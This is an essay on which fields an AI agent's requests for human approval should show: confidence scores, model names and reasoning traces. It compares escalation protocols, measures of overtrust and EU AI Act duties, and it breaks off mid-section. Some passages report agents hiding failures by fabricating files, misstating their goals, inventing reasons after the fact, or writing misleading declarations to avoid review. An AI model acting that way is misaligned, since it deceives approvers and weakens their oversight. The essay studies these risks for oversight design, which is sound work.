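# Confidence Scores, Model Identifiers and Reasoning Traces in AI Requests for Human Approval

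## What an escalation request contains and how overtrust is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as databases, email or a command line. Many organisations let their agents take routine steps alone but require a person's consent for a few others, typically those that spend money, contact people outside the organisation or destroy data. Before such a step, the agent or the software running it stops and sends an escalation request to a person, the approver, who approves or refuses the action.

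An escalation request has to name the action. Designers disagree about what else it should contain, mainly about three fields. A confidence score is a number or phrase for how likely the AI system is to be right about the action. A model identifier gives the name and version of the model that made the request. A reasoning trace is the text the model produced while arriving at the action (its "chain of thought"), or a summary of that text. Supporters of showing these fields argue that an approver can hardly judge a request without knowing how confident the system is, which system it is and why it proposed the action. Opponents argue that the same fields can make a bad request look good, so that the approver stops checking. Deciding whether to show a field requires evidence on whether it is accurate and how it affects the approver's judgement. Most of the experiments study people who get AI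 advice on questions with known answers, and few study people approving an agent's actions, so the evidence applies only partly to escalation requests.

Suppose an agent that cleans up a company's database asks to delete a table. It reports 93% confidence, names its model, and gives as its reason that nothing has read the table for 90 days. That is true, but a quarterly billing job read the table 91 days ago and is due to run again within a day or so. If the approver consents, the next billing run will fail. The request includes all three fields and no obvious falsehood, but it omits what reads the table and how often, which is the information that would settle the decision.

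### What triggers a request

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes a detailed protocol for such requests. When a trigger fires, the runtime (the software that executes the model's actions and enforces permissions) blocks the agent from making any further changes, sends a request to a designated person, and waits until the person answers or a deadline passes.

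Sato lists ten kinds of trigger. A written access policy can route an action to a person. The agent can declare that it needs human judgement. A monitored value can cross a preset limit, the wider mission can lapse while the agent is still working on it, or the laws of two jurisdictions can conflict. The agent can find evidence of grave harm or of a legal violation in the data it handles. The last three concern resources: a shortfall that the runtime predicts before work starts, a warning level reached during the work, and an exhausted budget. In the table case, the trigger would be a policy that sends every deletion to a person.

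Only one trigger, the agent's own declaration, depends wholly on the agent. For the harm, legal and resource triggers, Sato forbids the runtime to wait until the agent has expressed doubt. The confidence score is still used as a trigger elsewhere in the protocol. If the score is below a level set by the operator and the action is consequential, the runtime must first ask the approver for clarification. If the score is below a separate floor for that type of action, the runtime must tell the approver that the agent has reached the limit of its competence. An inflated score is therefore shown to the approver and can also prevent the clarification request and the competence warning. A reported score of 93% would clear most floors that an operator might plausibly set.

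### The Human Escalation Mechanism format

A field in a request can come from the agent, from the runtime, or from a separate checker, which is a program or second model that examines the proposed action and reports its own finding. The source affects how reliable the field is, because an agent that has misjudged an action will tend to repeat the misjudgement in its description.

In Sato's format, the runtime builds the request and signs it cryptographically. It fills in much of the content from its own records: identifiers for the session and the object at stake, the trigger, the object's current state, the actions that approval would allow, the people to contact and the deadline. The explanation of the action consists of the goal, the requested action, a confidence level and a "reasoning type", which the runtime copies from a declaration the agent files before each action.

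A companion draft, Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, defines these items. The confidence level is a number from 0 to 1 for the agent's own assessment that the action is appropriate. The runtime does not verify it, and Sato advises implementers to treat it as "a declaration, not a guarantee". Oddly, the same draft attaches the name "VERIFIED" to the band from 0.90 to 1.00, so the 93% in the table case would fall in a band whose name suggests a check that nobody has made. (Whether stated confidence matches actual frequency is the question of calibration, which needs measurements of its own.)

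The reasoning type is one of six labels, which declare that the agent followed a fixed rule, inferred the action from context, obeyed an instruction, acted to gather information, moved the mission to its next stage, or retried after a refusal. The agent also explains its reasoning in up to 1,000 characters of free text, but the summary in the escalation request omits this explanation. In the table case, the approver would therefore see "INFERENCE" and 0.93, but would see the claim about 90 days only if the agent had included it in the description of its goal. When the agent departs from its declared plan, the runtime also shows the approver the options the agent declared it had considered, with any reasons it gave for rejecting them.

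The September 2026 version also requires a summary of the agent's trust record, including its current trust score and trend. This summary is the format's closest equivalent to a model identifier, since both are meant to tell the approver about the source of the request. However, the record is tied to the agent, and an operator can change the agent's underlying model without changing the agent's name. The format has no field for the model's name, although an implementer could add one under the optional metadata.

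The signature shows an approver that the runtime sent the request and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the goal makes sense or that the confidence is deserved. The runtime also compares the action the agent takes with the action it declared. This catches an agent that does something else, but an agent that deletes exactly the table it named passes. The closest thing to a separate checker is a classifier that decides whether a request belongs to medicine, aviation or nuclear operations, where human review is mandatory, but it relies on the agent's own description of the goal.

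Sato requires that approvers see the full request. The runtime may not omit a required field on the grounds that the approver already knows it or does not need it, and a delivery service may not redact or summarise the request. An operator who hid the confidence level from approvers would breach the protocol.

However, nobody is obliged to follow the protocol. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and it expires after at most six months. In June 2026 the IETF's document tracker listed Sato's draft as an individual submission with one author and no publication stream. The "Standards Track" label in its header reflects Sato's intention. The text is also still unsettled. One earlier version had a placeholder instead of the list of request fields, which Sato restored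 in the next version. The draft is good evidence only of what one designer thinks an approver needs.

### Two formats without a confidence score

*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) instead keeps the language model out of the confirmation altogether. It is meant to prevent errors such as a travel agent program booking business class for a user who wanted coach, or a banking agent inventing an account number and sending money there. When an agent calls an airline's booking service, the airline's server checks whether its own policy requires confirmation, as it might for any flight over $100. If so, the server holds the booking and writes the text for the user. That text includes the operation, the parameter values, facts such as the price, and a plain description such as "the overnight flight from Newark to Madrid". The user logs in to a confirmation server, reads the text and accepts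 or rejects the booking.

The result contains no confidence score, no model name and none of the agent's reasons. The agent affects what the user reads only through the values it put in the call. Sato describes CHEQ as a confirmation that the agent elects to request, but in the July 2025 text the server's policy determines whether confirmation is requested. This design could help in the table case, because the database service would describe the deletion and can have access to its own query log. If the service's designers included the date and source of the last read among the facts, the approver would see the billing job. CHEQ does not require this, and the draft expired in January 2026.

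*ESCALATE.md* (2026) is a simpler convention for a plain-text file that developers place in a project's main folder. The template lists actions that always need approval, including deploying to production, sending external messages, moving money, deleting data, changing privileges and spending more than $100. It also specifies whom to notify, by email or Slack, and what happens if nobody answers. By default, the agent stops completely after 30 minutes. The notification contains the action in plain English, the agent's reason for it, the estimated cost, whether the action can be undone, the alternatives considered, a session number and the deadline. It does not include confidence or the model's name.

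The agent reads the convention's file when it starts, so the protection depends on the agent following the file, whereas Sato's runtime enforces the pause from outside the agent. The convention's site calls it an open standard but names no standards body and offers the site's own domain for sale.

| Item | HEM draft | CHEQ | ESCALATE.md |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Yes, from the agent's declaration | Yes, in the server's words | Yes, in plain English |
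| Reason | Goal and a type label | No | Yes |
| Confidence score | Yes, self-reported | No | No |
| Model name | No | No | No |
| Track record | Trust score and trend | No | No |
| Cost | In requests about resources | If the server adds it | Yes, estimated |
| Reversibility | When the request offers options | No | Yes |
| Alternatives | In some requests | No | Yes |

The invented request, with all three disputed fields, is thus fuller than anything these formats would produce by default. The dispute over fields is also partly about what an approver's job is. The ESCALATE.md list mostly covers consequences: what the action costs, whether anyone can reverse it, and what else the agent could do. In the table case, "cannot be undone" and "alternative: archive the table" would give an approver a reason to pause even if they didn't know about the billing job. Sato's confidence level and trust score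 describe the requester, so an approver who relies on them is judging the agent's reliability instead of the action.

### Overtrust, overreliance and automation bias

Overtrust is trust in an AI system beyond what its reliability on the case at hand warrants. An agent that is right about 93 deletions in 100 deserves a good deal of trust in general, but a reviewer who trusts it at all on the deletion that would break the billing run is overtrusting it.

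*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, a state of mind, from overreliance, a behaviour. Trust is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one has positive expectations of another party, while overreliance is described as adopting a wrong output or delegating when one should not. For an approver, overreliance means approving a faulty request, and underreliance means refusing a sound one. Ibrahim and colleagues connect these errors to the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation in Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology.

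Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself, is one of several explanations for overreliance. An approver who sees a 93% confidence score and approves without opening the query log shows automation bias. Another approver might not trust the agent at all but approve anyway, because forty requests are waiting and each refusal means an argument with a colleague. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, so the relation between trust and reliance is not linear.

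A questionnaire can measure whether a confidence score makes approvers feel surer of the agent, but not whether they now approve the wrong things. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this argument about the research as a whole. It adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect AI advice and to act on the difference, and it points out that a person who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well on agreement with it without exercising any judgement.

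Their review covers 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. The results are of limited use for understanding approvers because 20 of the experiments used novices and 20 used a sequential procedure. In that procedure, a participant typically answers a question alone, then sees the AI system's advice and may change the answer, so the experimenter can see a switch from right to wrong. An approver seldom records a verdict before opening the request, so a measure of overtrust usually has to rely on final decisions alone.

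### Separating judgement from leniency

Signal detection theory suits this situation. In this model, each request gives the approver an overall impression of how sound it is, and the approver approves those that make an impression above some threshold. Sound requests make a better impression on average than faulty ones, but the two groups overlap. Approvals of sound requests can rise either because the approver has learned something that separates the groups further or because the approver has lowered the threshold.

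Let H be the share of sound requests that the approver approves and F the share of faulty ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.4) is −0.25. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is discrimination, the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. It is 0 for an approver who cannot tell them apart. The second, c, locates the approval threshold. It is 0 when the approver errs equally often in both directions, positive for a strict approver and negative for a lenient one. The formulas assume that impressions of sound and faulty requests follow normal curves of equal width. They also need a definition of "faulty" that does not depend on the approver's decision; here a request is faulty if a person who knew all the relevant facts would have refused it.

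A test might use 100 invented requests, of which 80 are sound and 20 are faulty, like the table deletion. One approver handles them without a given field, such as the confidence score, and a comparable approver handles them with it.

| | Without the field | With the field |
|---|---|---|
| Sound requests approved (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Faulty requests approved (of 20) | 8 | 13 |
| H | 0.90 | 0.975 |
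| F | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 85 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| Threshold, c | −0.51 | −1.17 |

The field raises accuracy slightly, adding six correct approvals and five wrong ones. Underreliance fell from 8 cases to 2, and overreliance rose from 8 to 13. Discrimination barely changed, so the approver is no better at telling a sound request from a faulty one and has only lowered the threshold for approval. A field that really informed the approver would improve discrimination. If it led to 76 sound and 5 faulty approvals, for instance, d′ would rise to 2.32 while c stayed near its old value, at −0.49.

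Accuracy is misleading here because it depends on the share of requests that are faulty. If the approver behaves the same way, with the same H and F, but half of the requests are faulty, accuracy falls from 75% to 66% when the field appears. If only 5% are faulty, it rises from about 89% to 94%. With the original mix, someone who approved every request without reading it would be right 80% of the time.

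A lower threshold can be an improvement if the approver was too strict. Whether the shift amounts to overtrust depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If refusing a sound request does one unit of harm and approving a faulty one does k units, the errors in the table do 8 + 8k units without the field and 2 + 13k with it, so the field reduces total harm only if k is below 1.2. For an approver with a known d′, the theory gives the best threshold as c = ln(k × faulty/sound)/d′. With 20 faulty and 80 sound requests, that is about −0.90 at k = 1, 0 at k = 4 and about +0.60 at k = 10. At k = 1, the approver without the field is too strict and the approver with it is too lenient, by roughly similar amounts, which is why their accuracy is nearly the same. But losing a table that billing depends on surely does more than ten times as much harm as leaving an unused table in place for another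 week. On requests like that, both approvers are too lenient, and the field makes the second one more so.

A real experiment would need more faulty requests than this. With 20 in each condition, the rise in F from 40% to 65% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so chance alone could plausibly produce it. If an approver lets through all 20, z(1) is infinite, and the analyst has to adjust the counts before computing z. Ordinary work supplies few faulty requests. If one request in a hundred is faulty, an approver has to handle about 2,000 to meet 20 faulty ones.

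## The case for showing the fields

Organisations can rarely measure how a given field affects their own approvers, so people who write guidance for agent builders argue mostly from what an approver needs to do the job. Several conclude that approvers need to see more than the proposed action.

### Knowing why the agent proposes the action

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes design advice for developers of agents. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists common mistakes in approval systems, including showing reviewers the proposed action without the agent's reasoning, its data sources or the possible consequences. AWS says this turns review "into a formality". It advises developers to store the full context of the decision before the notification goes out, and to let the reviewer open it in the same interface where they approve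 or refuse. The raw material (prompts, tool outputs, retrieved documents, model responses) is too long for a notification, so AWS also asks developers to highlight the key factors. A companion page, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, specifies that each request should include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact, and the history of what the agent has done so far.

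Neither Amazon page recommends showing a confidence score or the model's name, so Amazon's advice supports only one of the disputed fields, the agent's reasoning. Amazon recommends showing that reasoning together with data sources and consequences, and gives no measurements of their separate effects. In the table case, a list of the programs that read it would supply what the bare request lacked, even without an explanation of why the agent wanted to delete the table.

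Reasons seem more necessary when the action is several steps away from the goal. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is asked to reduce customer churn and starts writing to the facilities team about office layouts. Without an explanation, the person in charge would be baffled and could only guess what to check. The agent can explain that customers whose sales representatives sit in the noisy open-plan area leave at a 40% higher rate, so it is requesting noise assessments and proposing to move some desks. The person can then check the figure or point the agent to better sources. They might also know that the newest representatives all sit in the open-plan area, in which case inexperience could explain the churn as well as noise does.

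OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper, argues more broadly that a user who sees the reasoning trace can spot errors, including an agent pursuing the wrong goal. An agent told to get automated tests to pass might propose deleting a table because it makes a test fail, but give the purpose as "remove unused data". That request could look the same as one to delete data that really is unused, and only the trace would reveal the agent's actual reason. OpenAI also suggests showing users what the agent received from tools and other agents, which could let them notice an outsider trying to manipulate it. Researchers disagree about how reliable traces are for such monitoring.

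This argument supports showing the text an agent writes while working towards an action, rather than an explanation requested afterwards. OpenAI warns that an agent asked afterwards to justify an action is likely to invent its reasons. If a request format includes a field for "the reason" but doesn't specify when the agent writes it, the field could contain either kind of text.

### Spending attention where the system is unsure

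Approvers often get more requests than they have time to review. In Sato's hypothetical example, a procurement agent sends 47 confirmation requests in 90 minutes, and the approver's time per decision falls from 45 seconds to under 3. OpenAI leaves open how users can easily find which of an agent's many actions are most likely to be mistaken. A confidence score is an obvious candidate for identifying them.

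Taken at face value, a score can tell an approver when a check is worth making. Let p be the probability that the action is sound, s the cost of a check that would reliably find a fault, and h the harm from approving a faulty action. The check pays for itself when

1 − p > s/h

Suppose a failed billing run costs $10,000 and looking through the query log takes $20 of an engineer's time. Then s/h is 0.2%, and the approver should check any deletion with a confidence below 99.8%. The agent in the table case reported 93%, which implies an expected loss of $700 from approving without checking. An approver who believed the score and did the arithmetic would open the log, so a high score need not encourage carelessness.

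The score can change the decision mainly for actions of moderate consequence. If a mistake would cost $100, the same check is worthwhile only below 80% confidence, so scores of 70% and 93% lead to different decisions. The check is worthwhile at almost any score if a mistake would be very expensive, and at no score if a mistake would cost less than the check. This somewhat limits the argument for showing the score, because organisations that send only their most consequential actions to a person have already excluded many of the cases where it would help.

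An approver with a long queue can also use scores to decide where to start. Suppose 10 of 100 requests are faulty and the approver has time to investigate 20. Choosing at random would catch 2 of the faulty ones on average. If 7 of them are among the 20 requests with the lowest scores, starting from the bottom catches 7. Unlike the calculation in dollars, which requires accurate scores, this works even if every score is too high, provided that faulty requests tend to score lower than sound ones.

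An approver can't tell from a single score how a request compares with others in the queue, since 93% might be the lowest score of the day or the highest. Sato's competence warning partly addresses this by showing the agent's confidence beside the minimum that the operator set for that type of action.

AWS advises that fixed rules should make the final decision on how risky a request is, rather than a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request. An attacker could plant text in that content to make the request look low-risk. A model's self-reported confidence is presumably open to the same attack, so it seems safer to use low scores to add checks than to use high scores to remove them.

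### Tracing faults and answering for decisions

A model identifier tells an approver little until somebody has learned something about that model. Suppose a company discovers that one version of its model misreads date ranges. An approver who sees that version named on a request to delete a table "unused for 90 days" has a specific reason to look up the dates. After a failed billing run, an investigator can search for every other deletion that the same version requested, whereas without the identifier all the company's agents are equally suspect. (Proposals for agent identity would extend this kind of tracing beyond a single company.)

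AWS recommends recording who reviewed the request, when the notification was sent and answered, what the operation was and what the reviewer decided. The model's version is not on that list, though a developer could add it. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, asks organisations to audit their human oversight regularly, and says automation bias is a growing concern as agents become more capable. To find out why an approver allowed a bad action, an auditor would need to know what the request showed.

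However, most of this only supports recording the fields, and the runtime can write a score, a version number and a full trace to a log that approvers never open. In Sato's protocol, for example, when one of the runtime's rules stops an agent that had expressed no uncertainty, the runtime logs the discrepancy for auditors and does not send the approver a separate alert. Over time, these entries could show which agents fail to recognise their own limits.

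The accountability argument supports showing the fields, not just storing them, when the approver may later take the blame. Approvers in Sato's protocol sign each decision cryptographically, which ties the outcome to a named person. If the agent reported 55% confidence and the operator withheld this from the approver, it would be unfair to hold the approver responsible for missing the warning.

### The Surfacing Obligation

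Sato's argument from completeness does not depend on the merits of any single field. Under the Surfacing Obligation, the runtime must show the approver all "governance-relevant information" with every request for a decision, and suppression by anyone violates the protocol. The ban on omitting or summarising required fields follows from this rule, as do some stronger duties. If the runtime detects an attempt at manipulation while a request is pending, it must notify the approver immediately. An agent that writes misleading declarations to avoid triggering a request counts as manipulative, and the runtime must refuse its action. Sato concedes that this last protection relies on a trained classifier and forbids implementers from presenting it as certain.

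The rule is attractive because whoever chooses what the approver sees can steer the decision. An operator who wants agents to run without interruption has an incentive to hide low scores, and an agent with a bad plan could leave out whatever would get it refused. A fixed list of fields that nobody may shorten prevents both from choosing what to show.

The Surfacing Obligation protects whatever is on the list of fields, but it gives a designer no way to decide what belongs there. The draft's definitions don't include "governance-relevant information", and in practice completeness means including the fields that Sato has required. Those fields leave out the model's name and the agent's free-text explanation.

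Sato also accepts that some content can sway an approver without informing them. The description of each option in a request may state that the action will delete the booking record, but not that it will "unfortunately" do so. The runtime computes a readiness score for each approver, partly from how fast they decide, and must not show it to them directly, although the request format includes a slot for it after a fatigue warning. An opponent of the three fields could accept the Surfacing Obligation in full and still argue that a poorly founded confidence score, like the word "unfortunately", sways approvers without informing them.

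### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

Sato presents the protocol as a technical specification for the human oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Articles 13 and 14 apply only to high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes two groups of these: stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration (Annex III), and AI embedded in products covered by EU product-safety law (Annex I). An agent that cleans up a company's database would probably belong to neither group, but one that asks a recruiter to approve the rejection of job applicants would probably be high-risk.

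In the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools, to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system. The duty about interpretation implies that if a request displays 93%, the recruiter must be able to find out what is 93% likely, though it doesn't imply that the request has to display a number.

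Article 14(4)(b) adds that overseers must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. It is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of mentioning it. Because the provision refers to awareness, a provider could arguably satisfy it with training and a warning, even if recruiters kept approving bad rejections. Article 14(1) separately requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which may require more. Sato overstates 14(4)(b) by citing it as a requirement that oversight systems prevent over-reliance.

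Article 13 covers what the provider tells the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions for use must contain, and some of these items resemble the three fields.

| Field in a request | Closest duty in Articles 13 and 14 | How it differs |
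|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | State the accuracy the system reached in testing, and known circumstances that affect it | Describes the system in general, not one action |
| Model identifier | Give the provider's identity and contact details | Names the company, not the model or version |
| Reasoning trace | Where applicable, describe the system's ability to help explain its output, and help deployers interpret it | Leaves the method open and need not appear in each request |

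Neither article expressly requires any of the three fields in an individual request, but a provider might still need one to comply. A recruiter who sees only "reject" and a name can hardly interpret the output, and giving the reasons would be a natural remedy. *Recital 72*, a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports this reading because it calls for designs that let deployers understand how a high-risk system works. But a list of the job requirements the applicant failed to meet might serve as well as the model's reasoning trace.

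Neither article applies yet, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for those rules and 2 August 2028 for the rules on AI in Annex I products.

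### What the case assumes

All these arguments assume that the fields are accurate. Faulty actions must at least tend to receive lower confidence scores, and the calculation in dollars also requires the scores to be calibrated. A trace must report what actually produced the action, and an identifier must name the version that ran. OpenAI's white paper acknowledges that models sometimes do not rely on their written reasoning, so showing it may create "a false sense of security".

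Approvers also have to be able to use what they see. OpenAI notes that agents can produce thousands of words of reasoning per action, more than a user can follow. Anthropic warns that too much detail overwhelms people, while too little leaves them unable to judge. A summary would be quicker to read but might leave out the assumption that mattered. The recruiter or engineer also needs to know the subject well enough to recognise a bad reason, and to have enough authority to refuse. The case for showing the fields holds only if they help approvers tell good requests from bad ones (a higher d′), rather than just making them more willing to approve.

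Finally, the fields have to add something to what approvers could check for themselves. In the table case, an approver who already has the query log open learns nothing from the statement that nothing has read the table for 90 days. For an approver who has not thought of the log, the statement helps mainly by suggesting where to look. An approver who then checks the log one day further back will find the billing job.

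## The case for withholding some or all of the fields

Opponents of showing the fields doubt that they help approvers tell sound requests from faulty ones, largely because in most designs the agent that asks for approval also supplies the evidence for granting it.

### The requester writes the evidence

This matters even if nobody intends to mislead. An agent normally sends a request only after settling on an action, so the reasons it gives are mostly the ones that led it there. In the table case, the agent cited 90 days without a read because that made the deletion look safe. If it had searched one day further back, it would have found the billing job and probably sent no request. Approvers therefore mainly see cases where the agent's evidence pointed towards acting, whether or not that evidence was good.

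An agent can give almost as convincing a reason for a faulty request as for a sound one. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are sound, and the agent gives a plausible reason for 99% of the sound ones and 95% of the faulty ones. Just under 81% of the requests with a plausible reason are sound, compared with 80% of all requests. An approver learns almost nothing from reading the reason, but may feel much better informed. In that situation, the field makes approvals more likely while barely improving their accuracy.

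Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach a similar view from fieldwork in a computational biology lab that tests coding agents. They call an agent's own account of why it acted a "poor, if not harmful" substitute for reliable auditability, because such accounts are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They argue that builders should design the audit record themselves and not delegate it to the agent. They mainly criticize accounts written after the work, which OpenAI's white paper also treats as unreliable, so their argument applies less directly to a trace that the model produced while working toward the action.

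*Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, a guide from the software company Atlassian, tells teams not to rely on an agent to judge its own confidence, and to define the triggers for escalation themselves, such as missing context or a change above a set size. It still accepts a low-confidence signal as one possible trigger. The guide is product guidance and offers no data, but it is reasonable to treat low scores differently from high ones. A low score counts against approval, so the worry about advocacy hardly applies to it.

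The worry is also weaker for the model identifier, since the runtime can fill it in without asking the agent. A well-regarded model's name could still reassure an approver about an action that deserves a closer look.

### Reading in place of checking

The timing of the fields matters as well as their authorship. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring, in which people agree more often with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An engineer who might have started by asking what uses the table starts instead with the 93% confidence score and a claim about 90 days. However, hiding the three fields would remove only part of the anchor, because the request still has to name the action, which tells the approver what the agent recommends.

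An explanation can also lead an approver to skip the check it describes. An approver who reads that nothing has read the table for 90 days may feel that somebody has already looked at the query log.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that, in an early study with 12 users, people accepted plausible outputs from an agent without evaluating them thoroughly and noticed the lapse only in retrospect. In the main experiment, 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Participants often missed the silent defects but were still highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

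This comes closer to an approver's job than most experiments on AI advice do. But the study compared kinds of output, not requests with and without a confidence score or a trace, so it can't show that hiding a field would have helped. The participants who misread the evidence needed to know more about what they were looking at, which is a different problem from having too much to read.

Interviews suggest that experienced people take similar shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. According to Mitchell and colleagues' account of the findings, developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Approvers who treat a reasoning trace the same way are checking whether the plan makes sense,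 but the error may be in a fact the plan assumes.

Such habits may not correct themselves. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 users who could work alone, accept an AI answer unchecked or verify it. Only verifying showed these users whether an answer was correct; accepting one unchecked gave them a noisier and more optimistic signal. When seeing colleagues accept answers unchecked also made doing so more attractive, the model's measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to about 0.51. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and were not measured in a real office. But the assumption about learning fits approvers, since someone who approves the deletion without opening the log gets no sign of a mistake until billing fails.

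### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's argument

Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They first argue that the person using an agent must pursue their own goal while also judging each step the agent proposes, often by approving one prompt after another. After enough prompts, people stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. The sources cited for this range from work by Cummings and colleagues (2013) on boredom in people supervising unmanned vehicles to an anonymous author's website on coding patterns. The effect is plausible and widely reported, but those sources don't establish how quickly it sets in for people approving an agent's actions.

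Continued use of AI wears down the skills that oversight needs. An engineer who no longer writes queries, for example, will eventually struggle to read a query log. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes the same point about AI, that people stay competent to oversee a system by practicing the work the system now does for them.

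Mitchell and colleagues do cite data here, mostly on activities other than overseeing agents. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied the risk of skill loss among endoscopists who had used AI in colonoscopies, but their study was observational, so other causes are hard to exclude. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which Mitchell and colleagues treat as initial evidence of a negative cognitive effect. For agents, they rely on interviews and self-reports, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. They also cite Shaw and Nave's experiments on "cognitive surrender", where people stop evaluating AI output and just adopt it. The experiments had 1,372 participants, according to the trade site Solutions Review. That is a sizeable sample, but adopting an answer without evaluating it in an experiment is different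 from losing a skill over months. Nobody in this literature seems to have tested the same approvers before and after a long period of overseeing agents.

Even if the skill loss is real, it is only an indirect reason to withhold the fields. The engineer loses practice because the agent does the database work, and would lose it just as fast if requests contained no confidence score. Hiding the fields would help only if it led approvers to open the log and do some of the work themselves.

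Mitchell and colleagues also say that explanations can increase inappropriate trust, that users seldom engage with each detail, and that an explanation may be wrong or act as an anchor. These claims rest on experiments with people who received AI advice, so they have better support than the claim about long-term skill loss. It is still conjecture that explanations do more harm to approvers whose judgement has already declined.

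### The training feedback loop

Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and they often evaluate deployed agents by signals such as task completion and user disapproval. If they count approvals as successes, they treat a tired approver's quick consent as evidence that the request was good. Training can then favour whatever gets quick consent, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such requests encourage approvers to check even less, which makes their later approvals even less useful as feedback.

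In the hypothetical test of 100 requests described earlier, the approver approved 80 requests without the extra field and 91 with it. Training that rewarded approvals would therefore favour requests with the field, which would raise the reward by about 14%. But if approving a faulty request does ten times as much harm as refusing a sound one, the field would also increase the harm from errors by half, from 88 units to 132.

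Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential", and there is little direct evidence for it. They cite Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that people prefer and trust models that agree with them more often than other humans would. They also cite Sharma and colleagues (2026), who found that users rated Claude conversations favourably even when their own beliefs or actions were drifting away from reality. Both results make it credible that approval can diverge from good judgement. But both studies examined conversations, and neither shows a developer training an agent on approvals of its actions or the agent's requests becoming more persuasive as a result.

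A more serious possibility is that an agent learns which failures its overseers tend to miss. Guo and colleagues (2026) showed that agents can hide a failure by fabricating files or by substituting other sources for ones they could not reach, which supports the claim that an agent's report can conceal a problem. The claim that agents will tailor their explanations to what a particular overseer is unlikely to inspect goes further and is a conditional prediction.

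According to the same paper, developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, which is cheaper than human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues think this weakens the hope that human feedback will correct bad behaviour. But it could also weaken the loop, because a developer who doesn't train on approvals can't reward an agent for winning them. The loop would survive if the models giving the feedback had learned from careless human judgements.

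### The reply on transparency

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tooling and transparency are necessary but not enough, so improving explanations, traces and logs would not fully solve these problems. First, approvers have to use their judgement to evaluate an explanation, and continued AI use may have weakened that judgement. Second, a better screen can't fix a shift that is too long or an approver's lack of subject knowledge, which are matters for the organisation.

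The reason about organisations is convincing whether or not approvers have lost skills, since even a perfect explanation barely helps an approver who has three seconds to read it. The reason about judgement is a weaker argument for withholding fields than it looks. Checking a query log also takes judgement, probably more than reading a summary. If approvers' skills have declined, they may need more help from the request.

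In a separate position paper, *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem*, Passi (2025) goes further and argues that effective human oversight of agents is currently infeasible, partly because agents' work is hard to observe and partly because of a "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent turns a person's goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either stage. According to Mitchell and colleagues, Passi argues that the current approach to transparency in agentic systems is incompatible with effective oversight. They take from the paper the complaint that displays are designed around the system's processing, when they should be designed around what the person needs to understand.

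In an example of the problem from the later work with Singh, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words to work out which two US presidential birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. Most people wouldn't read that much to check the names of two cities. Passi and Singh conclude that transparency should be "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning that a person should see the few cues that reveal a failure while there is still time to act. This supports choosing fields carefully, but it doesn't imply that approvers should see nothing about the agent's reasons.

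### Three versions of withholding

A designer who accepts some of this could still adopt quite different policies. In the table case, they would work as follows.

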